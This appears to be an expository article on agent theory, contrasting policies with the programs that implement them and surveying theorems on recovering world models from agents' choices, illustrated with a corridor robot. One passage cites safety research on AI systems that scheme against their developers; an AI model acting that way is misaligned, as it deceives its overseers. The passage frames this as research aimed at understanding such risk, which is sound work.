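# Structural assumptions about how agents implement their policies

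## Policies, programs and internal structure

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a delivery robot or a person. Researchers can describe an agent by its policy, which lists what it does in each situation it might meet, or by the mechanism that picks its actions, including its stored data, its memory and the steps of its computation. Much of agent theory works with policies alone, so its theorems hold for any mechanism and therefore reveal little about the mechanism itself. Proving more requires a structural assumption, which is a restriction on the kind of program that may compute the policy, such as a fixed amount of memory or a limit on computing time.

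### Environments, histories and goals

A robot is in a corridor of twelve cells, numbered 1 to 12. Each cell has a charging bay on one side and a wall on the other. The bay is on the left in odd-numbered cells and on the right in even-numbered cells. The robot can move left, move right or wait. The bay doors sometimes stick, so moving towards the bay gets the robot in with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in its cell. Moving towards the wall or waiting always leaves it in its cell. After the robot has charged, any action takes it to one of the twelve cells, each with equal probability.

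The environment is everything outside the agent that the agent can affect and get information from. The corridor is a simple kind of environment called a controlled Markov process. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, defines one by a set of states, a set of actions and a function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. The corridor has thirteen states (the twelve cells, and "charging") and three actions. From cell 3, P(charging | 3, left) = 0.9 and P(3 | 3, left) = 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached cell 3. Most textbooks add a reward to each step, but a controlled Markov process has none, and success depends on a separately stated goal.

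The robot can read the cell numbers, so the corridor is fully observed. If its number reader broke and it could sense only whether it was charging, it would be in a partially observed environment, where an agent's observations may leave the state uncertain.

A history is the finite record of states (or observations) and actions up to the present. If the robot starts in cell 3, tries the door, finds it stuck and succeeds on the second try, the history is 3, left, 3, left, charging.

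In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write goals in a small fragment of temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. A basic goal names some states or actions and says whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals combine into sequences, such as "charge, and at the next step be in cell 4", and into alternatives, where completing any one of several sequences is enough. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. "Charge eventually" has depth 1, and the sequence ending in cell 4 has depth 2.

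A policy maps each history, and the goal if there is one, to a single action (a deterministic policy) or to probabilities over actions (a stochastic policy). The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every history from a given starting state. This probability is the product, over all steps, of the chance that the policy picks the recorded action and the chance that the environment then moves to the recorded state. A robot that always goes left in cell 3 produces the history above with probability 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it goes left there only 80% of the time, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0576.

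Markovian policies depend only on the last state, while others depend on more of the history. For example, a robot with a broken number reader could alternate between moving left and right, and from any cell it would eventually reach a bay with probability 1. This policy is not Markovian because each move depends on the direction of the previous one.

### Agent functions and agent programs

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The agent function is a mathematical mapping that assigns an action to every percept sequence, meaning everything the agent has perceived so far. The agent program is a concrete implementation of that function running on a physical system. In principle, an experimenter can tabulate the function from outside the agent by trying every percept sequence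 and recording the response, repeating each sequence many times if the agent randomises. The function takes the whole percept sequence as input, but the program receives only the current percept, so it must store any earlier information that its choice depends on.

Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of another textbook, make the same distinction using different terms, with a "controller" that implements a "transduction". Agent functions and transductions are policies, and agent programs and controllers are programs.

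Russell and Subramanian define the relation between programs and policies precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A machine runs a program one time step at a time. Each step takes the program's internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. Doing this for every possible percept sequence yields exactly one agent function, or policy, which the program "implements" on that machine. Many programs may implement the same policy, but a particular machine may have no program for it, because the machine must produce each action in time. Their example is tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. A program could find the best move by searching the game to its end, but it would run out of time long before finishing, so no program on that machine implements the policy of playing as well as possible under tournament rules.

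### Three programs for one corridor

Suppose now that the goal is to charge eventually, and that three engineers each write a program for the robot.

The first engineer stores a table with one row for each cell from 1 to 8 and adds a default action, "right", for any other cell. The second engineer writes a rule that sends the robot left if the last binary digit of the cell number is 1 and right if it is 0. The third gives the robot a map of cells 1 to 8 that records where each action leads, and a search procedure that tries actions on the map until it finds one that ends in a charging bay. If the search finds nothing, the robot waits.

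| Program | Cells 1 to 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with default "right" | left at odd, right at even | right | right |
| Last binary digit | left at odd, right at even | left | right |
| Search over a map of cells 1 to 8 | left at odd, right at even | wait | wait |

A tester who starts the robot in cells 1 to 8 a million times will find no difference between the three programs' actions, but their actions differ in cell 9. Because 9 is 1001 in binary, the digit rule sends the robot left, and the robot eventually charges with probability 1. The table program pushes the robot against the wall forever. The search program has no entry for cell 9 on its map, so it leaves the robot where it is.

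Strictly speaking, the three programs have different policies that agree on eight inputs, and small changes to the programs would change where they differ. If the table program defaulted to "left", it would succeed at cell 9 and fail at cell 10. If the search program had a map of all twelve cells, it would match the digit rule along the whole corridor. Different programs can also have exactly the same policy. A program that divides the cell number by two and checks the remainder has the same policy as the digit rule in a corridor of any length. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, gives in *Behavior versus structure* the examples of x + x and 2x, and of sorting algorithms that return the same sorted list by quite different steps.

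Russell and Norvig's chapter describes all three designs, as table-driven, simple reflex and goal-based agents. They reject the table as impractical because of its size. A table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The corridor table is tiny only because it ignores past percepts. With thirteen possible percepts, a table covering every percept sequence of up to ten steps would have about 149 billion rows. The goal-based design takes more computation than a reflex rule, but it can accept a new goal. If the goal changes to staying out of the charging bays, the search program can use the same map to find that waiting is enough. The table and the digit rule have no input for a goal, so they would have to be rewritten.

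### The case for describing only the policy

Theorists who leave out the agent's program do so mainly for generality. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They define an agent as a probability measure over actions given the history, and say that how the agent arrives at those probabilities is "left open". It could be an algorithm, a function that no computer can compute, or a human pressing keys. Richens and colleagues also leave out the program. They prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its policy, however the agent was built or trained. Their procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it applies even to a system whose owner keeps the internals private.

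Russell and Subramanian give another reason for not specifying an agent's internals at the outset. A definition that required logical reasoning, for example, would assume that acting well takes reasoning, which some roboticists deny. Leaving the internals open also lets a designer treat planning and reasoning as ways to find the right action, and divide the system into parts in whatever way works.

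### The case for looking inside

Nobody ever has the whole policy of a complicated agent, only its behaviour on the inputs somebody tried. Legg and Hutter give an example from intelligence tests that is similar to the corridor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, and a tester who expects the robot to go left at cell 9 is relying on a similar preference. That expectation is a guess about the program, and it is wrong for a robot that runs on the table.

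Philosophers have argued that a machine with an enormous table of answers could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. A machine passes this test if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Legg and Hutter concede that the objection applies to every test that considers only external behaviour.

Untested inputs matter most to AI safety researchers. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, notes that people arguing about dangerous AI often start from a particular kind of system, such as one that schemes against its developers, and then reason informally about how likely training is to produce it. Altair wants theorems about that likelihood and hopes to show that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, meaning a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of values. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must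 Know*, similarly asks which internal structure is necessary for competent action, whereas classical results had shown only which structure is sufficient.

A policy by definition already covers cell 9, so, as a defender of the black-box description can point out, anyone who knew the whole policy would have nothing left to learn about the robot's behaviour. This is correct, so the disagreement is about what an observer can know. Structure is valuable because knowing it can help an observer predict behaviour on untested inputs from behaviour on tested ones. How far those predictions extend depends on how much of the structure the observer knows. Dovetail's page claims that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, but this goes too far. The search program has a map, a goal and a planner, yet it does nothing useful at cell 9. To predict that, an observer would have to know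 where the map ends.

### What counts as a structural assumption

A structural assumption restricts which programs may compute a policy, and even a modest restriction can determine much of the policy. Suppose an engineer opens the robot and finds a deterministic circuit with no memory, which receives only the last three binary digits of the cell number. Cells 1 to 8 cover all eight possible endings, from 001 up to 111 and then 000. Cell 9 is 1001, which ends in 001, as cell 1 does. The circuit receives the same input at both cells, so the robot must go left at cell 9 because it went left at cell 1. Cell 10 must match cell 2, and so on down a corridor of any length. Testing the first eight cells therefore determines the entire policy, whereas without the assumption it determines only what the robot does in those cells. The assumption also excludes the table and search programs, which both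 treat cell 9 differently from cell 1. If the engineer has misread the circuit, the prediction is unsupported.

Vardhan (2026), in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, first allows a controller to be anything that determines behaviour, whether a circuit, a program or a neural network, and then asks what changes when the controller has only finitely many internal states. Winter Cross (2026), in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, also assumes a finite-state machine, arguing that one can prove nothing meaningful about a policy's structure without assuming something about how it is implemented. Altair suggests a cap on the length of the program's description, which would rule out very large tables.

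Theorems about agents usually rest on other assumptions too, which are easy to mistake for structural ones. The most common is competence. Richens and colleagues require that the agent's chance of reaching each goal, up to some depth, be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. Suppose the goal is to charge at the next step, starting from cell 3. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, and a robot that goes left 80% of the time succeeds with probability 0.72, which is 20% lower, so δ must be at least 0.2. This requirement restricts the policy but not the program that implements it, so a table with all twelve rows meets it just as well as the digit rule does.

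Rationality assumptions concern the pattern of an agent's preferences. In the classical theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but it need not contain a utility function or calculate anything. Assumptions about training concern where the program came from. Training the robot on cells 1 to 8 could produce either the digit rule or the eight-row table, which score the same on those cells, and an engineer could also have written either by hand. Training may well favour one over the other, but showing this requires evidence about the training method.

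Richens and colleagues assume determinism, which restricts the agent's policy, and Cifuentes drops this assumption. Full observation is an assumption about what the agent can perceive in its environment.

A structural assumption can also limit behaviour. If the robot with the broken number reader has a deterministic program and no memory, it makes the same move in every cell, so it can charge from at most six of the twelve. With one bit of memory to record its last move, it can alternate moves and charge from all twelve. Russell and Norvig describe the same problem for a robot vacuum cleaner that has lost its location sensor, and note that the robot can also avoid it by choosing its moves at random.

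## What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues addressed the remaining case, recovering the model from a policy and the goals it responds to. Their theorem is a good test of how much can be learned from a black-box description of an agent.

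### A choice between two bets

Suppose the door in cell 3 of the corridor has worn out, and going left there now gets the robot into the bay with probability 0.3. A tester wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The robot starts in a charging bay, and the tester sets it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- move left first, and then, out of 50 tries at the door of cell 3, get in at most k times;
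- move right first, and then, out of 50 tries at the door of cell 3, get in more than k times.

The robot makes a try each time it goes left from cell 3, and any amount of time may pass between tries. Every action has the same effect in a charging bay, so the first move only commits the robot to one of the two bets.

After that move, the robot needs little skill. Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment whose probabilities never change and in which every state is reachable from every other, so some policy gets the robot back to cell 3 with probability 1. In the corridor, the robot can enter the bay beside it, come out in a random cell, and repeat until it comes out in cell 3. The best chance of winning either bet therefore depends only on the door. The number of successes in 50 tries follows a binomial distribution with an average of 15, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of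 a coin that comes up heads 30% of the time.

A competent robot moves right if k is 5, because more than 5 successes are almost certain, and left if k is 30. The tester raises k one step at a time, notes the value at which the robot's first move switches from right to left, and divides it by 50 to estimate the door's probability.

Each try uses two subgoals (be in cell 3 and go left, then be charging or not charging at the next step), and the first move uses one more, so N tries need a goal depth of n = 2N + 1. Fifty tries need a depth of 101. The goal language has no direct way to express a count, so the tester must write "at most k" as a list of every order in which the successes and failures could occur. For fifty tries, the two bets together list 2^50 sequences, about a quadrillion.

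### How far an imperfect agent can shift the answer

A perfect robot switches to betting "at most k" when k reaches the median, the first value at which that bet is the better one. A robot with failure rate δ may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least (1 − δ) times the better bet's. The table shows the chances of winning for values of k near the median and which bets a robot may choose at two failure rates.

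| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Permitted bets, δ = 0.1 | Permitted bets, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.328 | 0.672 | more than k | more than k |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | more than k | either |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | at most k | either |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.316 | at most k | at most k |

At δ = 0.1 the robot has to switch at 15, and the estimate of 15/50 = 0.30 is exactly right. At δ = 0.5 it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate could be 0.28, 0.30 or 0.32.

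To cover every case, Richens and colleagues observe that if the switch comes at k*, the number of successes must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being k* or more, and the same of being k* or less. For δ = 0.1 that is 0.47. No value far from the average can have so much probability on its far side. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which caps the probability that a random quantity lies far from its mean in one direction, turns this into a limit on the error. With p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, the theorem is

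|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the right-hand side is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068, which guarantees an estimate between 0.23 and 0.37. This range is much wider than the example needed because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues prove a sharper result, in which the error shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n. A tester using binary search needs at most six questions to find the switch among 51 values of k. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition table.

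The bound is weak for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand tries, the bound at the same depth and failure rate would be 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Such a door would most likely never open in 50 tries, so a competent robot would bet on "at most k" for every k from zero up, just as it would if the door were locked.

For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper. With δ = 0.9, it reaches the same 0.068 at depth 901. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent which achieves long goals even with a high failure rate must have learned a highly accurate model. But this conclusion requires the agent's failure rate to stay constant as its goals get longer, and few agents meet that condition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state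 and the goal exceeds any given failure rate below 1 at some depth. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that does 1% worse than the best possible at a step will do about 63% worse at a goal that repeats the step a hundred times.

The choice of goals has also drawn criticism. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find these goals unnatural and point out that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This seems to describe the proof accurately. A robot that always takes the better side of a bet about a door must be acting on the door's odds, and the theorem's contribution is to quantify how precisely. In the theorem's favour, the proof requires the agent to be competent only at the bets the tester offers, about n per transition, and an agent that could handle every goal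 of depth n would handle these too.

If two features of a state change at the same step, even a perfect transition table gives only the probabilities of the combinations and usually does not show which feature influenced the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may therefore be optimal for every goal in its own environment without this causal knowledge, although earlier work by two of them showed that adapting to changed environments does require it. The theorem also locates the model in the policy, which leaves open whether any part of the mechanism stores or uses it.

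### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues proved that this is not a defect of their method. They considered an agent that is optimal for every goal it must meet at the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to land in a given set of states. If the robot is in cell 3 and is told to charge at the next step, it goes left whether the door opens 90% of the time or 3%.

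The proof takes any complete list of such best actions and constructs an environment in which all actions have identical effects, so every list is optimal there. The probability of any particular transition in this environment can be any number from 0 to 1. The agent's choices therefore put no limit on any single transition probability, but they still show how actions compare. If the robot goes left, then going left is at least as likely to lead to the bay as going right.

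### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. Each agent estimated a model from its record and used it to plan. The extraction procedure had access only to the agent's choices. In the simplified version they used, the agent chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures.

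None of the agents met the theorem's assumption. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. Bets on long runs make such failures almost inevitable, even when an agent's estimate is only slightly wrong. Suppose an agent puts the worn door's probability of success at 0.35 instead of 0.3. If it has to bet on either 20 successes in a row or 50 failures in a row, it will choose the successes, although the failures are about 500 times as likely. Its failure rate on that goal is 0.998.

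The recovered models were nevertheless accurate on average. The mean error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 4% or less. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it was still 0.155 at depth 600. The error levels off because deeper goals can only recover the agent's own model more precisely, and that model, learned from limited data, has errors of its own.

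Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, even if that model is wrong, the same procedure recovers the model with the same error bound. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure works on imperfect agents, but it provides no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one, because every agent tested had a model from the start.

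### Agents that randomise or cannot see where they are

A deterministic agent has to put its whole weight on one bet, but a randomising agent can hedge. Cifuentes shows that hedging hides the environment only partly. The tester looks for the k at which the more likely first move changes, and with N tries the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

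For the worn door, with δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, this comes to about 0.113, compared with 0.068 for a deterministic agent. The result requires δ to be below one half. A robot that picks its bet by tossing a fair coin, and then carries it out as well as possible, wins half the time whatever the door's probability is. The best possible chance of winning is at most 1, so this robot's failure rate is at most one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door's probability.

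Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent cannot fully observe its environment. Suppose the robot's number reader has broken, so the robot never knows whether it is in cell 3. It can still win its bet with the best possible probability by moving at random after the first move, because it will eventually make 50 attempts to go left from cell 3. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 regardless of what the robot can sense, although the robot may win without being able to tell that it has.

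So all the information is in the agent's first move, and the rest of its behaviour can be aimless. Cifuentes gives two reasons for this result. First, goals in this framework have no deadline, so wandering does not hurt the agent's performance. If time mattered, moving at random might no longer be optimal, and the theorem might fail. Second, the goals refer to the true states, which the agent cannot see. To bet well on these goals, an agent must know the odds of events it never observes, and it is hard to see how it could have learned those odds from its own experience.

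If the goals refer to observations instead, the agent's choices may reveal nothing about its environment. For example, if every state looks the same to the robot, any goal about what it will observe is either certain to be met or impossible, so the best policy is the same for every set of transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one can recover from such goals in less extreme cases.

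In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study partially observed decision processes (POMDPs) and get further by assuming that the environment returns to its start from time to time. A tester can then recreate a given history and test the agent from that point repeatedly. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of how observations follow one another. Recreating a long history exactly could take an enormous number of attempts, so they also accept histories that lead to nearly the same belief state (the probabilities over the hidden states). This adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

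### Simpler bets

Cifuentes also reduces the quadrillion sequences to two. The robot can meet the goal by either moving left and then succeeding r times in a row, or moving right and then failing s times in a row. Richens and colleagues used this kind of bet in their experiment. Cifuentes calls the number of alternative sequences the goal's width, so these goals have width 2. The robot's best chances of completing the two sequences are p^r and (1 − p)^s, and its first move shows which is larger.

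For the worn door, let s be 50. A perfect robot prefers the run of successes up to r = 14 and the run of failures from r = 15. Only probabilities between about 0.292 and 0.302 are consistent with both choices. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Cifuentes proves this for optimal deterministic agents and, with somewhat deeper goals, for deterministic agents with any failure rate below one half. For these imperfect agents, the rate is faster than the one in the original theorem.

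However, these goals are achieved too rarely for anyone to check the robot's competence at them by watching results. The chance of 50 failures in a row at this door is about 1 in 55 million, and the chance of 14 successes in a row is about 1 in 21 million. Writing down the original bets takes a quadrillion sequences, but near the switch each bet has close to an even chance of succeeding, so a tester could measure how often the robot wins them.

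### Certifying one transition at a time

A real agent is likely to know some parts of its environment well and others badly, and one bad transition can ruin a failure rate that has to hold for all goals. Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only at goals that depend on a single transition. Their bets offer exactly r successes out of N tries against exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers r + 1 when p is above (r + 1)/(N + 1) and r when p is below it, so its switch places p between two neighbouring points on an evenly spaced grid. For a deterministic agent with δ below one half, the error is at most

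1/( 2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ) ) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

In the worked example this is about 0.039. The second term does not shrink as N grows, so the original bound eventually becomes tighter than this one. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, that happens at a depth of about 580.

Before certifying a transition, the procedure checks that the agent's answers are consistent with the true transition probability, which the tester must already have from a simulator, logged data or direct measurement. The certificate can therefore be used to audit what an agent knows, but not to learn about an environment the tester does not understand. Lu and colleagues prove that some check of this kind is necessary. If an agent is incompetent at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same choices would be competent. A tester who merely assumed competence could infer that false environment, just as the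 robot's tester would accept its estimate of 0.35 for the door.

In their experiments, which again used agents that planned on an explicit model, the bound at n = 100 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. They then placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-cell maze, and the agent found near-optimal routes to both. It moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

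### How many bits an optimal policy carries

All these results come from asking an agent about many goals, but most agents in reinforcement learning have only one, which is to collect as much reward as possible. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They proved that in an environment with n states and m actions, the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits, where each bit halves the range of possibilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits.

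An observer starts out knowing the reward but nothing about the environment, and treats every possible table of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. Policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, so with m actions and n states there are m^n of them. Each policy is optimal in some region of the space of environments.

The proof shows that the regions of environments where each policy is optimal have equal volume and overlap only on a set of zero volume. Given two policies and any environment, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in each state where they differ creates a new environment in which the second policy does exactly what the first did in the old one. The second policy is therefore optimal after the swap wherever the first was optimal before it. Swapping preserves volume, so the two regions are equally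 large. Two policies can both be optimal only where their rewards are equal. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference in reward is an analytic function of the transition probabilities and is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the space of environments to 1/m^n of its size, which provides n log m bits of information.

The result holds for any state-based reward that is not the same in every state, whether the agent discounts future reward, adds it up over a fixed period or averages it over unlimited time. The observer's starting beliefs need not be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves them unchanged. The corridor is one of the zero-volume exceptions, because all three actions are equally good in a charging bay and so several policies are optimal.

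Forty-six bits is little information about an environment of that size, which has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. A policy for one reward needs to record only the best action in each state. The agents that Richens and colleagues study reveal far more because they give another answer for each new bet.

By the theorem, an agent that maximises reward over a single step still carries n log m bits of information about its environment, provided it might start in any state. Its choices show which action is best in every state, and on average those comparisons rule out most environments. Such an agent reveals "nothing" only in the sense that its choices put no guaranteed bound on any single transition probability.

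Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended the result to agents that are suboptimal, randomise, have memory or see only part of the state. They also stress that it concerns only the amount of information in a policy, not the form that information takes inside an agent.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older than these theorems. People often trace it to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby consider a system whose events occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds to each event, possibly at random. The event and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

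Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators responds to each event in one fixed way. Suppose that one of the most successful regulators sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Moving some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less spread out and the regulator more successful, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as successful as possible. Any responses it mixes must therefore lead to the same outcome, so always using one of them is simpler and equally successful. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule from events to responses a model of the system. They concede that other regulators can be equally successful without being models in this sense, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

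The good regulator theorem proves much less than its paper's title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. For example, suppose a gallery's lighting depends on the weather and on whether the blinds are open. With the blinds closed, the lamps give the same light every day. A controller that always closes them is perfectly successful, and it counts as a model of the weather because it responds to each kind of weather in one fixed way. Yet it needs no weather sensor, and nobody could learn anything about the weather from its actions. Richens and colleagues also object that the policy may be constant, and they do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

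Wentworth also proved a stronger version, for a regulator that sees only part of the system and maximises expected utility. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extends it to regulators that minimise entropy, and allows the outcome to be partly random. A regulator can maximise expected utility by choosing the best response to each observation separately. Doing the same for entropy may not minimise it overall, because two responses that each make the outcome predictable can leave it unpredictable overall if they lead to different outcomes.

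Harwood shows that the best regulator, if it contains no unnecessary randomness or complexity, responds differently to two observations only when they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. If two readings on the gallery's barometer both mean a 70% chance of sun, the controller responds to them in the same way. It behaves as if it had calculated the chance of sun and then discarded the reading. This is closer to what people mean by a model, although the controller that always closes the blinds still meets this condition.

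A critic commenting on Harwood's post objected that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modelling anything, and that low entropy is a poor definition of regulation because it ignores whether anyone wanted the outcome. A heater that held the room at exactly 35 degrees would be a perfect regulator by that definition. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and that reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal but rarely sufficient. He also says that all the good regulator theorems, including his own, concern only the relation between inputs and outputs.

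## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, like the good regulator theorems, relies only on an agent's inputs and outputs. The title suggests that the agent has a model inside it, but concluding that a competent agent has a model and uses it requires further premises about the mechanism.

### From a model in the policy to a model in use

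The full argument would go like this:

1. The agent succeeds at goals up to a certain depth, with a limited failure rate.
2. So its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities, within a margin of error.
3. So the program that computes the policy also determines them.
4. So some part of the program represents them.
5. So the program uses that part to predict what its actions will lead to, and chooses accordingly.

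Line 1 is the assumption of competence, and the theorem gives line 2. Line 3 follows because anyone with the program can run it, offer it the bets and calculate the probabilities. In this sense, Richens and colleagues are right that a sufficiently capable neural network must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Lines 4 and 5 do not follow. An astronomer could calculate a town's latitude from a printed list of its sunrise times, but no entry gives the latitude, and people who look up a sunrise time don't use it.

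Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", for example in planning, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

Three robots can give the same answers about the worn door in cell 3, which opens 30% of the time, while using different mechanisms. Suppose a tester offers them bets on 50 tries. The first robot stores the probability 0.3 and calculates which bet is likelier to win for each k. The second stores only the number 15 and moves left whenever k is at least 15. The third has a table of 51 rows, with "right" for k from 0 to 14 and "left" for the rest. The tester arrives at the same estimate for all three, 15/50 = 0.30. If the tester then changes the bet to 200 tries, the first robot calculates that it should switch to left at k = 60, the second still switches at 15, and the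 third has no rows for the new bets.

Whether the second robot has a world model depends on the definition. Dividing 15 by 50 gives the transition probability, so the robot has an estimate of it in the sense that Richens and colleagues use, but its program never uses that estimate to predict anything.

Evidence for lines 4 and 5 has to come from inside the agent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for activations that represent the state of the world, then alter them and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. An engineer could do the same to the first robot by changing 0.3 to 0.6 and watching all its bets shift. Richens and colleagues argue that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The objection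 is stronger when researchers take the consistent response for granted than when they test for it and could have found otherwise.

Nayebi can infer more about the mechanism by assuming that the policy depends on the history only through a memory state. Suppose the robot's number reader fails just after showing 5 or 6, where the doors are still sound, and a tester asks the robot to bet on whether going left will get it into a bay. The chance is 0.9 in cell 5 and zero in cell 6. A robot with the same memory state in both cases must bet the same way, so it does badly in at least one. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that call for opposite bets, with each probability at least γ from one half. If the two histories lead to the same memory state in every test, the average failure rate is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). For γ = 0.4 that is 0.44, so a robot that does better on such bets must remember which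 cell it was in.

This constrains the mechanism only loosely, because it determines which histories the memory must keep apart, but not how. A table with a separate row for every history satisfies the theorem trivially, because it keeps all histories apart. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing failure rates have matching memories, up to a relabelling of the states, but only if neither memory makes distinctions that the bets do not require. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

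### A machine that converses from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses intelligently by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations that two people could type in an hour and stores those in which one party's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is up.

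The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view rules out only some mechanisms, such as searching a list of stored conversations, and does not require every intelligent being to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and contribute to their journals but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason.

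A table can also meet the conditions of the world-model theorem. Suppose a deterministic agent has a failure rate of 5% for all goals up to some depth. Whenever it achieves a goal, it does so after finitely many steps, and there are finitely many such goals. So there is some number of steps, T, within which the agent achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. A table that lists the agent's action for every goal and every history of up to T steps, with a default action for longer histories, therefore has a failure rate of at most 10%. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* points out that in a finite environment, such tables can come as close to optimal as one likes.

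The theorem applies to this table, as to any policy with that failure rate, so a tester can recover the transition probabilities from the table's answers. But the table never predicts the result of an action, so line 5 of the argument is false for it. Line 4 is true only if the whole table counts as the part that represents the probabilities.

### How large the table would have to be

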